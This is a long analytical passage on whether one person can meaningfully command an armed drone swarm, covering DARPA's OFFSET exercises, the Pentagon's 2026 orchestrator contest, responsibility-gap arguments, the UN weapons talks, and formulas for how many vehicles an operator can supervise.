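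During the mission, the commander saw the plan as a tree above the model town. Some branches had a signal, drawn as a red button under a raised cover, and the tactics behind it stayed on hold until the commander pressed it. In a typical first phase, aircraft surveyed the outsides of buildings. Each region had its own signal, so the commander could send aircraft out one region at a time to reduce the risk of collisions. The second phase used what they had found to locate an important target, and the third secured it. The commander decided when conditions were right for each phase. Tactics could also begin without the commander, either at the start of the mission, when software issued a signal, or when an earlier tactic was complete. The planners therefore set in advance how many of these decisions the commander would make.

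The commander could also depart from the plan. Suppose an aircraft had found a clue on one building and the commander wanted a closer look. The order would pass through the system as follows:

1. The commander points at the building in the model and selects the tactic "Surveil."
2. The commander can name individual vehicles by call sign, give a label shared by a group, or leave the choice open.
3. If the choice is open, a central program called the dispatcher picks vehicles that have the right equipment and are close to the building. To survey the outside it needs a set number of aircraft with forward-facing cameras and one with a camera that points down. It pays no attention to the model of aircraft.
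4. The dispatcher translates the tactic into instructions that the vehicles can follow. For some tactics it also keeps their tasks from conflicting, and for others the vehicles exchange positions and do this themselves.
5. Each aircraft plans its own route, climbs above the rooftops, flies to the building and descends to inspect it. If its battery runs low, another can take its place automatically.

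The commander chose the building, the task and the time, and software chose the aircraft and their routes. During the mission, the commander could look up a vehicle's planned route, end a tactic from a side panel or call a single aircraft home, though vehicles sometimes lost contact when something blocked the radio link. Adams and colleagues note that specifying which vehicles to use gave the commander more control but took longer. This supports the view that one person can keep authority over a swarm as a whole, because a commander who usually addressed the group could still direct one member when that seemed worth the time.

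The evidence is weaker for the choice of targets. The organisers used printed tags similar to QR codes to represent enemies, civilians and bombs. When a camera read a tag, software looked up its number in a table, and the entry triggered the vehicle's response. The table already listed which tags were hostile, so neither the commander nor the software had to judge whether a man in a doorway was a fighter, which would be the hardest part of the job in a real town.

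### The Pentagon's orchestrator contest

The OFFSET commander picked tactics from a menu, but the Pentagon now wants commanders to be able to speak to a swarm. On 13 January 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) launched a prize challenge worth up to $100 million, together with the US Navy and General Donovan's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The unit wants an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions for many kinds of vehicle. According to DIU (2026), companies had until 25 January to enter. Those selected would go through increasingly difficult "sprints" and drop out if they failed to complete one.

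In *Team Players*, Strachan attributes this sample order to DIU: "Shadow that vessel at twenty kilometers and avoid radar exposure." The commander is meant to choose the ship, the distance and the constraint, while software decides which vehicles to send, what routes they take and how much exposure is too much.

A commander choosing from a menu is limited to behaviours that somebody has prepared and perhaps tested, whereas a spoken order can ask for anything. Strachan expects the orchestrator to resemble a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and warns that such models fill gaps in their instructions and make assumptions. He wants any delegation of authority to be explicit, limited and reversible, so that the software never has to infer what authority it has. Understanding an order and turning it into the right targets are separate problems.

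Donovan described the human as "the ethical decision maker," who must always keep "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why." This requires something close to foresight, the second condition of tool-like authority. It is a strong demand, because someone who understood why a swarm was about to attack a given vehicle would be well placed to object. But he did not say that a person must approve each target. In the same statement he asked for effects, the military term for attacks and other actions against an enemy, at greater "speed and tempo," which would leave the decision maker less time to understand what the swarm is doing.

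Several AI companies entered, and most of what is known about their roles comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. OpenAI joined two defence companies that the Pentagon had selected. Two of the people interviewed for Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) said OpenAI's technology would only translate spoken orders into digital instructions. They said it would not be used to operate the swarm or integrate weapons, and would have no targeting authority.

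The role of Elon Musk's companies is less clear. Singh's Reuters article relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI were competing, which Reuters could not confirm. The Decoder describes OpenAI's role as narrow but says xAI is working on the full project, which may or may not include target selection. In its launch announcement, DIU asked for software to understand, task and coordinate vehicles but did not mention choosing targets.

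Google's proposal was among the successful ones, but the company withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported that Anthropic also submitted a proposal while it was arguing with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models. The Decoder says Anthropic wanted guarantees that nobody would use its technology for autonomous weapons without human oversight.

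On 19 November 2026 the Pentagon announced that the program had advanced. Senior Chief Petty Officer Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who works on the military's uncrewed systems, said the orchestrator "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations" and that the military and industry were building capabilities that reduce operators' workload (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026). The Pentagon will publish the results only when the contest is complete, so outsiders can't yet check either statement.

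ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that evaluators tested the entries live and considered whether each one reduced the operator's workload and could work with different vehicles. An orchestrator could do both and still leave its operator unable to say what the swarm would hit. The operator may even have less work because the software makes more of the decisions.

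### An officer commanding a unit

Officers have always commanded groups without directing every member. An officer who orders a company to take a bridge doesn't decide who shoots at whom, but people still consider her to be in command. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli point out that soldiers who have practised a battle drill can manoeuvre together with little or no communication. They also describe military decisions as a division of labour, in which some people gather intelligence, others develop targets, and staff often exercise control on the commander's behalf. If a commander can delegate this much to other people and keep her authority, also delegating routes and spacing to software seems like a small addition.

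The officer can keep her order short because her soldiers fill in much of what she leaves out. They know without being told that taking the bridge doesn't include shooting a family crossing it. If they find it crowded with refugees, they can hold their fire and report back, and if she tells them to shoot anyway, they can refuse. A swarm has only what its designers and planners gave it, so its commander has to anticipate much more when giving the order.

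Soldiers' ability to refuse orders complicates the comparison with a platoon. It limits their officer's authority, and in that respect a swarm that always obeys is more like a tool than a platoon is. But the commander of an obedient swarm also loses a check on his mistakes. Designers can restore part of that check by programming the drones, for example, to withhold fire outside a boundary or to consult a person when they need guidance. These rules work only in cases that somebody anticipated and the software recognises, whereas a soldier can refuse for a reason that nobody foresaw.

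The commander of a hundred soldiers works through lieutenants and sergeants, each of whom can notice that an order no longer makes sense. When one person commands a hundred drones, software replaces all those intermediate leaders. Their absence matters far more when an order concerns whom to attack than when it concerns who searches which street.

### A gunner firing into an area

A gunner who fires rockets at a patch of ground chooses the place, the time and the number of rounds, but not which soldiers there will die. People still say the gunner attacked that ground, and they hold the gunner and the officer who gave the order responsible. Kupriienko had this in mind when he compared ten drones hunting for tanks to rocket artillery. A person who sends a swarm into a set area likewise chooses that area and limits the effects to it, even though no person chooses each hit.

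The comparison works only if the box is small. A drone that flies at 15 metres per second for 20 minutes can travel 18 kilometres, and a circle of that radius covers about 1,000 square kilometres. No commander can know who is in an area of that size. A 500-metre square is about 4,000 times smaller, and someone could look it over before launch.

Rockets stay near their aim point because of how they fly, but a swarm relies on software to keep it in its box, and that software needs the drones' positions. An enemy who sent the drones false position signals could in effect move the box, perhaps without the operator noticing. But an operator can recall a swarm, unlike a rocket, as long as the radio link holds.

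The comparison also depends on what the person is willing to have hit. A gunner must assume that the rounds may strike anything in the area, and so should fire only if that is acceptable. A commander who sends in a swarm on the same terms has chosen a target in the same sense, since the target is the area and everything in it. But much of the appeal of an armed swarm is that it might distinguish a tank from a bus. Suppose there are three tanks in a village with two hundred residents. The gunner would hold fire, while the swarm's commander might attack because he trusts the drones to hit only the tanks. If they do, far fewer people die than under shelling. But the commander wasn't willing to have the whole village hit, so he can't say that the village was his target, and he relied on the software to determine which things in it were tanks.

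## The view that command over a swarm is authority in name only

Critics of swarm-level command accept that one person can send forty drones to search a valley, but doubt that this person has much say over whom the drones kill. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that someone who switches on an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

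The best-known critics are the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the laws of war, the campaign group Human Rights Watch, and the international coalition Stop Killer Robots. They mostly write about autonomous weapons in general, while Verbruggen's 2019 paper is about swarms. Between them, they argue that a person's approval easily becomes a formality, that nobody can predict what the swarm will do, and that nobody can fairly be held responsible for the result.

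Stop Killer Robots and Cordula Droege of the ICRC disagree about the remedy. Stop Killer Robots would ban any autonomous weapon that targets people or that people can't meaningfully control. Droege sees no need to ban every autonomous weapon, but wants a treaty with prohibitions, above all on machines that target human beings, according to Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026).

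### Approval without judgement

An operator who authorises a strike may have stopped following the operation, lost track of the situation or accepted the machine's recommendation without examining it. Verbruggen regards this as a loss of control even though a person made the final decision. By the silence test, such an operator is still in the loop. The problem is more serious the less often operators reject bad recommendations.

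Verbruggen also asks whose intentions an order expresses, and compares two American air-defence systems, the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot. Before each mission, Aegis commanders write rules that limit how the crew may use the system, and someone must insert a physical key before it can fire. Patriot operators choose between modes that engineers programmed beforehand, so they have much less room to fit the system to the mission. Some analysts conclude that Aegis carries out the commander's intent, while Patriot carries out the intent of its designers and testers.

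A swarm commander who picks plays from a library is more like the Patriot operator than the Aegis operator, since programmers decided beforehand what each play includes. But Aegis is automated too, so designers of automated systems can leave commanders more discretion. The OFFSET planners did something similar when they chose which steps would wait for the commander.

Zachary Kallenborn, an American analyst of drone warfare, made the more drastic argument in 2020 that armed, fully autonomous swarms are weapons of mass destruction, because they could kill a great many people and could not reliably tell civilians from soldiers. The label is questionable, since governments normally reserve it for nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and forty drones with small charges may do less damage than one large bomb. His argument also doesn't cover a swarm whose targets people approve,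 if there are enough people to do it properly.

### Orders without foresight

The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported that the ICRC contrasts autonomous weapons with a bullet, whose path a shooter can predict. Unpredictability is a legal problem as well as a practical one, because the laws of war forbid indiscriminate attacks, including those whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. In a working paper for the United Nations talks, the ICRC (2026) therefore supported a draft ban on using autonomous weapons when nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as required.

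*Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, says older automatic weapons caused less concern because operators sat next to some of them and could switch them off if the surroundings changed. They also fired at simple targets such as incoming shells, so it was fairly clear what might set them off. PAX lists swarms among the developments that make human control harder. Stop Killer Robots says simulations can indicate how simple autonomous weapons will behave but can't reliably test complex ones.

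These warnings apply most to decentralised swarms, whose group behaviour emerges from drones responding to their neighbours. Verbruggen says that not every design has this problem and that researchers may yet find ways to verify such swarms.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines which learn create a "responsibility gap". We normally blame people for what a machine does only if they could have predicted and controlled it, and the makers and users of a learning machine may be unable to do either. In 2007 another philosopher, Robert Sparrow, applied the idea to weapons that choose their own targets. His argument runs roughly as follows:

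1. A war can be fought justly only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned users that the weapon might choose the wrong target, or if its choices went beyond what they had programmed.
3. The commander is not responsible if the weapon's choices were outside the commander's control.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish it in any way that matters.
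5. So it is wrong to use such weapons.

The argument is weakest where it moves from partial to complete loss of control. A commander who can't predict every target may still know that the weapon often makes mistakes, and can be blamed for using it anyway. Human Rights Watch made a legal version of the argument in 2015, saying that prosecutors would struggle to prove that an operator intended an unlawful killing, and that victims who sued manufacturers would face immunity rules and high costs. These obstacles don't settle whether somebody deserved blame, but they may keep a victim's family from getting a court to rule on it.

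Verbruggen worries that blame will fall on the wrong person. She thinks people must remain fully accountable for what autonomous systems do, but asks whether it is fair to put that burden on an operator who is struggling to control a swarm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the United Nations talks that real responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control. In its view, such control requires users to understand how the weapon works.

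### What would make control meaningful

The phrase "meaningful human control" is popular partly because it is vague. Verbruggen found that scholars use it to mean a person's place in the decision loop, the stages at which people can intervene, a way to preserve legal responsibility, or a principle of design. Russia has complained that the phrase politicises the talks, and the United States has called it divisive.

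In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a more exact meaning. They proposed two conditions, both of which must hold:

- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If a commander would call off an attack because a family had arrived, the system must also hold back when a family arrives. The software need not understand why.
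- **Tracing.** What the system does can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and what effects it may have. This person must also recognise that others can rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

Neither condition requires somebody to approve each attack. A mine-hunting swarm with no operator could meet both if it reliably attacked only mines and an officer understood how it worked. An armed swarm could fail both, even with an officer approving every target, if the officer didn't know how the software found targets and the software ignored signs of civilians.

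The tracing condition is close to the answerability condition for tool-like authority, but it also requires understanding. An officer named as responsible in the regulations does not meet it if nobody has explained the system to him. The tracking condition is harder to check because, to be sure a swarm meets it, testers would have to know how the swarm behaves in every situation in which a decent commander would change his mind, and nobody can list them all.

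### The reply from command responsibility

People who reject the responsibility gap point out that armies already hold commanders responsible for things they didn't do themselves. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a military commander can be guilty of crimes committed by forces under his effective control, even if he wasn't present. This applies when he knew, or should have known, that they were committing or about to commit crimes and didn't take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

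The doctrine of command responsibility doesn't transfer neatly to drones, as Human Rights Watch argued in 2015. It makes a superior liable for the crimes of subordinates, and a drone can't commit a crime because it has no intentions. The doctrine also requires the superior to have effective control, which the critics say a swarm's commander lacks.

A better reply is to treat the swarm as a weapon and the order to launch it as the commander's own act. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the targets are not civilian. They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. A commander who launches a swarm without finding out how often it misidentifies vehicles has arguably broken that duty, regardless of what the drones do after launch.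 The duty also applies to staffing, and a tribunal could ask why a commander used one officer to check targets when ten were available.

On this reply, the fault lies before launch, when a person did make a decision. The reply is weaker when the commander took every reasonable precaution. A state must still compensate for violations by its armed forces, but if nobody broke the law, there may be no violation.

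### One truck and forty drones

Suppose a commander orders 40 drones to find and strike rocket launchers in 12 square kilometres of farmland during the next hour. An officer must approve each target. One drone detects a truck loaded with irrigation pipes and classifies it as a launcher. A second drone classifies it the same way, so the software marks the target as confirmed. The approving officer sees a still picture with the words "launcher, confirmed". Five more requests are waiting, and she approves this one after fifteen seconds. A third drone hits the truck and kills the driver, a farmer.

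| Person | Knew | Did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | The area, the time limit, a report that most residents had left, and a test result showing that the software mistakes 1 per cent of other vehicles for launchers | That this truck was there, or what the software counts as confirmation |
| Developer | That both drones run the same program, and that few farm vehicles appeared in the tests | That the army would use the swarm over farmland |
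| Approving officer | The picture, the label and the length of the queue | That the second drone would probably repeat the first one's mistake |

No one knew that the truck was civilian. Each person lacked information that another had, and together they had good reason to doubt the label. That differs from Sparrow's case, in which the weapon's choice was beyond everyone's control. An army could close much of this gap by requiring people to pass on what they know. If the developer kept quiet about farm vehicles, much of the blame is his. If he reported the problem and the commander ignored it, that blame shifts to the commander. The officer is least to blame, although she gave the final permission, because other people decided how much she saw and how long she had.

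The commander could also have foreseen more than the table suggests. Suppose the drones look at 60 vehicles that are not launchers. With an error rate of 1 per cent, the chance of at least one false identification is

1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 45 per cent.

If the officer catches half of these errors, the chance that she approves at least one wrong target is still about 26 per cent. The commander could have known that an error was fairly likely, though not which vehicle would be hit. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which understates the risk to the other trucks in the valley once one has been misidentified, because software that misreads one load of pipes is likely to misread the next.

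The swarm fails the tracing condition because nobody in the chain understood both how the confirmation worked and where the army was using it. It probably fails the tracking condition too. Everyone involved would have wanted the drones to spare a farmer, but the software reacted to the shape of the load and would have reacted the same way if a child had been standing beside it.

Now suppose that the developer had tested farm vehicles, the commander had understood the results, and the officer had been given two minutes for each picture. A drone might still hit a truck, and perhaps nobody would be to blame. The same can happen with a human pilot, because the law tolerates honest and reasonable mistakes. But an investigator can ask a pilot what he saw and judge whether his belief was reasonable. Without the officer, nobody would have held any belief about the truck, and the investigator could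 judge only the decision to launch.

### Limits that governments could put on an order

Critics who don't want to ban every autonomous weapon propose limits that keep an attack small enough for a person to judge beforehand. Since 2021 the ICRC has recommended banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. For the rest, it recommends limiting the type of target and the duration, area and scale of use, allowing them only in places without civilians, and requiring a person who can supervise them and switch them off in time.

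| Limit | In the case of the 40 drones | What it would not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Only objects that are military by nature, such as launchers | Mistaking a truck for a launcher |
| Area | Twelve square kilometres, or less if nobody can survey that much | Harm to anyone inside it |
| Duration | One hour, so that the morning's information is still roughly right | A farmer coming home within the hour |
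| Number of attacks | For example, three, after which the drones need a new order | A mistake among the first three |

None of these limits would certainly have saved the driver. But the limit on attacks would have prevented the software from repeating the mistake with thirty other trucks, and a ban on use near civilians might have prevented the mission.

With a swarm, it matters whether a limit applies to each drone or to the whole order. If each drone may attack once, forty drones may attack forty times. If each may fly for thirty minutes but is replaced when its battery runs out, the swarm can hunt for days. An army could also cover a whole province by assigning each drone a small area within the limit. A rule written for a single weapon would barely restrict a swarm unless it limited the total attacks, time and area that one order may authorize.

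### The United Nations talks

Governments discuss these rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draw up elements of a possible instrument "without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). This left open whether the instrument would be binding.

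The experts' report, adopted on 4 September 2026, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one or more weapons and technological components that operate together and can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari points out that this could cover a changing network in which one part finds the target, another validates it and a third attacks. A swarm often works this way, so a drone that carries only a camera might count as part of a weapon. The description also depends on what the system can do, so read literally, it could cover a swarm whose operator approves every target, if the operator can turn that requirement off.

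Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomed the report's statement that human control and judgement are necessary to comply with the law, but said Russia, the United States and others had weakened the text, which lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* reports that the American and Russian delegations also removed a requirement for a person to check AI-identified targets before a strike, which was the closest thing in the draft to target approval.

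The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 and ran into the early hours of the 21st. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiations on binding rules, and most of those present wanted such a mandate. Løvold (2026), who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the wording was weakened on the last night. At about two in the morning, the draft still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, after Russian objections, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

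The experts now have until 2028 to develop an instrument and may recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding agreement remained open, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

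The four countries most relevant to swarms took different positions:

- **Russia** led the opposition. Diplomats told The Guardian that it had stalled deliberately and in bad faith, as Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* relates. Its delegation reportedly lacked instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.
- **The United States** also declined to commit to a binding treaty, although the same diplomats said it had looked for a compromise. It told the conference that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed the need for human control of autonomous weapons that week.
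- **China** expressed support for a new protocol or readiness to accept one. This may cost it little. In a 2022 working paper, China described the "unacceptable" weapons it wanted to ban as having several features, including that nobody can stop them once they start. A swarm with a working recall command could fall outside that description.
- **Ukraine** was also among the states that supported a protocol or would accept one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), even though many Ukrainian companies are working on autonomous drones.

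Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the convention, as states did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008. In October 2026, 163 states backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly. Such a treaty wouldn't need Russian or American consent, but it would bind only the countries that joined.

### The objection that existing law suffices

Russia and the United States, among others, argue that existing law is enough, Reuters reported in March 2026 in an article carried by ThePrint. Their case is reasonable, because the laws of war already require every attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions, whether the weapon is a rifle or a swarm. Many states must also review the legality of a new weapon before they use it. The United States has its own policy, Directive 3000.09, which requires appropriate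 human judgment over the use of force.

Parts of the proposed instrument did little more than repeat these duties. The December 2025 draft in CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) would allow states to use autonomous weapons only in accordance with the laws of war, which already govern the use of all weapons. A treaty containing only such provisions would hardly change how anyone commands a swarm.

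General duties, however, leave a good deal undecided. A commander must take feasible precautions, but no treaty specifies whether that includes knowing the software's error rate, or how many targets one officer may approve in an hour. More than 100 states want new law because they think these weapons raise problems that nobody foresaw when the old rules were written. Courts could settle such questions case by case, but only after people had died, and few of these cases reach a court.

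The provisions dropped in September would have answered some of them. If existing law already obliges armies to use only weapons they can predict, keeping a sentence about predictability should have added no new restriction. States that wanted it removed may have expected that it would. They may also have feared that opponents would use vague words such as "explainability" to challenge lawful weapons.

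## How many vehicles one person can supervise in the laboratory

No treaty limits how many drones one person may supervise, and researchers looking for a natural limit have reached different answers. In simulators, operators have handled from one to about fifteen vehicles, while advocates of swarms speak of hundreds. Both can be right, because the number depends mostly on how often each vehicle requires human attention and for how long.

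### Fan-out and waiting time

The usual measure is fan-out, the estimated number of vehicles that one operator can handle at a required level of performance. It combines two times. Neglect time is how long a vehicle performs acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator then needs to bring it back to acceptable performance. The formula, which *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) credits to work by Olsen and Goodrich in 2003, is

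fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

If a drone can fly alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of help, one operator can supervise 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5 drones. The operator helps drones A, B, C, D and E in turn, which takes 75 seconds. By then, A has been flying alone for 60 seconds and needs help again.

This timetable leaves the operator no spare second and assumes that they notice every problem at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added the time a vehicle spends waiting for the operator:

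fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

With 10 seconds of waiting, the answer falls to 60 ÷ 25 + 1 = 3.4, or three drones in practice. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. It also waits while the operator works out what to do, but Cummings and Mitchell count that as part of the interaction time.

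They measured these delays in a simulated attack on enemy air defences. Twelve people, nine of whom had flying experience, each supervised four drones in two half-hour sessions. Seven events forced a change of plan in the easier session and thirteen in the harder one. Three people used each of the four versions of the software. The simplest version listed the schedule in a table, and the most automated one armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

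On average, queues caused 35 seconds of waiting, and problems the operator had not noticed caused 264 seconds. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 per cent of all waiting in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. When Cummings and Mitchell included the delays, their estimates of fan-out fell by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the software. The version that fired by itself had the smallest drop. Another version warned of busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. In the harder session, its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages mean little, but the time lost to unnoticed problems is striking for a task with only four drones.

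The formula assumes that the vehicles are independent. An operator can leave four drones alone while helping a fifth only if the fifth drone's trouble doesn't shorten the time the others can manage by themselves. The formula also assumes that the operator attends to one vehicle at a time, since it divides neglect time into separate interactions. Cummings and Mitchell consider this second assumption realistic for hard problems, because people can switch quickly between them but can solve only one at a time.

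Vehicles wait longer for the operator's attention as their number rises, so a 10-second wait measured with three drones would underestimate the wait with ten. Cummings and Mitchell offered their formula as an upper limit, not as a prediction of how many vehicles a given person could control.

### One order, many exceptions

A swarm breaks the rule that each interaction serves one vehicle. As *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* points out, a single command to many robots reduces the interaction time per robot and so raises fan-out. If a 15-second order goes to *n* drones, each one costs the operator 15/*n* seconds. With a neglect time of 60 seconds, the formula then gives

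60 ÷ (15/*n*) + 1 = 4*n* + 1.

The formula gives 201 for a group of 50 drones and 2,001 for a group of 500. The result is always larger than the number of drones in the group, so the formula no longer sets a limit. This is the mathematical basis for the claim that one commander can control a swarm of any size.

The claim holds for orders but not for exceptions, meaning problems that concern one drone and that no order to the group will settle. A drone may lose its position, get stuck behind a building or find something that its software can't classify. The more drones there are, the more often this happens. The share of the operator's time that exceptions take up is

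load = number of drones × exceptions per drone per second × seconds to handle each one.

If each drone needs 20 seconds of help every 50 minutes (3,000 seconds), 100 drones take up 100 × 20 ÷ 3,000, or two-thirds, of the operator's time. At 150 drones the operator has no time left, and 200 drones produce a third more work than one person can do.

The operator runs into trouble well before 150, because exceptions don't arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random and each takes the same time to handle, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before the operator starts on a problem:

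average wait = load × handling time ÷ (2 × (1 − load)).

| Drones | Share of the operator's time | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33% | 5 seconds |
| 100 | 67% | 20 seconds |
| 130 | 87% | 65 seconds |
| 145 | 97% | nearly 5 minutes |
| 200 | 133% | grows for as long as the mission lasts |

Going from 100 to 145 drones increases the work by less than half but makes the wait more than fourteen times as long. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance dropped significantly once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. By that standard, the limit in this example is 105 drones.

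*Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on robots that learn to handle objects, applies the same calculation to ten robots that share one human helper. Measurements of a single robot suggest that the ten would take up between 8.5 and 31 per cent of the helper's time, depending on the task. According to the paper, such averages do not show the most alerts that could arrive together or the longest a robot could wait.

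For an armed swarm, this warning matters more than the averages, because drones in a swarm share software, radio links and airspace, and so often fail at the same moment for the same reason. If a jammer disables the navigation of 20 drones, the operator needs 400 seconds to deal with them all, and the last one waits more than six minutes. One such event would overwhelm the 100-drone operator in the table, even though that operator had a third of the time to spare.

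Measurements of strain suggest that much of a supervisor's burden comes from stepping in when something goes wrong. In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026), volunteers directed a swarm through a language model while sensors recorded their heart rate and skin conductance. The readings suggested less stress when the swarm carried out its subtasks unaided, and more when a subtask failed and the volunteer had to go back to the language model. The number of robots also seems to matter. *From One to Many* (2024) found that people rated a task as harder when more robots were active, particularly in longer sessions. *GURU* (2026) reports that in DARPA's OFFSET exercises, where one person supervised 100 robots, the measured workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold.

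Engineers can raise the limit by making exceptions rarer. If each drone needs help every 500 minutes instead of every 50, a thousand drones produce the same load as a hundred did. Engineers can also let software handle exceptions without asking the operator. The operator loses no important decision when a drone with a low battery flies home by itself. But if the exception is a truck that may be a rocket launcher, letting software handle it takes an important decision away from the operator.

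### What the software does and what the operator has to do

The best early comparison of laboratory results is a review by Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*. For each of several simulator studies, they recorded the largest number of vehicles an operator had handled effectively and estimated how much of the work the software had done.

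| Task | What the software did besides keeping the aircraft stable | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Flying a small surveillance drone and using its camera | Nothing more | 1 |
| The same, with an autopilot | Navigated | 2 |
| Combat drones whose software proposes targets and routes | Made plans, which the operator approved or rejected | 4 |
| Suppressing enemy air defences | Helped with navigation and with choosing between options | 5 |
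| Munitions that search a wide area | Navigated, detected targets and chose which munition should attack | 8 |
| Redirecting cruise missiles in flight | Did all the navigation and proposed assignments for approval | 12 |

The figure of twelve comes from an experiment by Cummings and Guerlain with simulated Tomahawk missiles. The operators dealt only with the mission, such as which missile should go to which target, and left everything else to automation. By the reviewers' classification, the operators still approved what the software proposed, so the highest number in the table came from people who delegated navigation but kept approval. This supports the distinction between delegated flight and delegated targeting only to a limited extent, because the reviewers assigned the levels of automation afterwards and call them approximate. A missile also makes a single fast trip, leaving its operator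 little time or fuel to do anything except change its goal.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether operators do better when they must approve actions or when they can only veto them. In studies by Ruff and others that the review describes, people supervising up to four drones performed best, understood the situation better and trusted the system more when they had to approve actions. Cummings and Mitchell found that a veto could improve performance in scheduling tasks. Having to approve every action keeps operators informed, but the requests can overwhelm them when there is a lot to do.

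Unreliable automation lowers the limit because the operator has to check it. Ruff and his colleagues attributed part of the poorer performance with unreliable software to lower trust, and the effect was stronger when each operator had more vehicles. In a search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) calculated that one operator could manage 2.30 robots (the fan-out) if the robots could plan for themselves and 1.66 if they couldn't.

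The display can matter as much as the automation. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, asked five experienced military drone operators to monitor the technical condition of five simulated aircraft. At first the operators called up one aircraft at a time and compared its readings with a paper checklist. Checking one aircraft took about 5 minutes, finding the source of a fault took about 13, and the operators couldn't imagine supervising a sixth aircraft. The researchers then showed all the aircraft on the screen together and marked readings that were close to or outside the normal range. Checking time fell to 2 minutes and stayed there when the same operators supervised ten aircraft, so the checklist method had caused the apparent limit of five.

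After further changes to the display, Porat and colleagues concluded that an experienced operator could supervise up to 15 aircraft but control only three. Control meant managing the mission and the camera as well as watching for faults. A headline that says one person can "handle" 15 drones may refer to either task.

Porat and colleagues also compared one operator with a team controlling the same number of vehicles, and the team usually did better. One operator did better when the tasks were similar or the search areas overlapped, because team members had to spend time coordinating. This exception weakens the case for a hierarchy of 31 supervisors for 125 drones. Drones in a swarm often do similar work in adjoining streets, so splitting them among 25 operators may cause confusion, although checking separate targets is easier to divide.

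### Civil aircraft and cars

Companies that want to fly cargo drones and air taxis without a pilot on board also hope to have one person supervise several at once. Aerospace America, an aerospace engineering magazine, reported that researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center and the Florida Institute of Technology studied the idea. They flew five real drones together, each with its own supervisor, and then ran simulations in which one supervisor had several. The supervisors consistently said they could not monitor multiple vehicles at once and would need automation to handle routine tasks so they could deal with emergencies.

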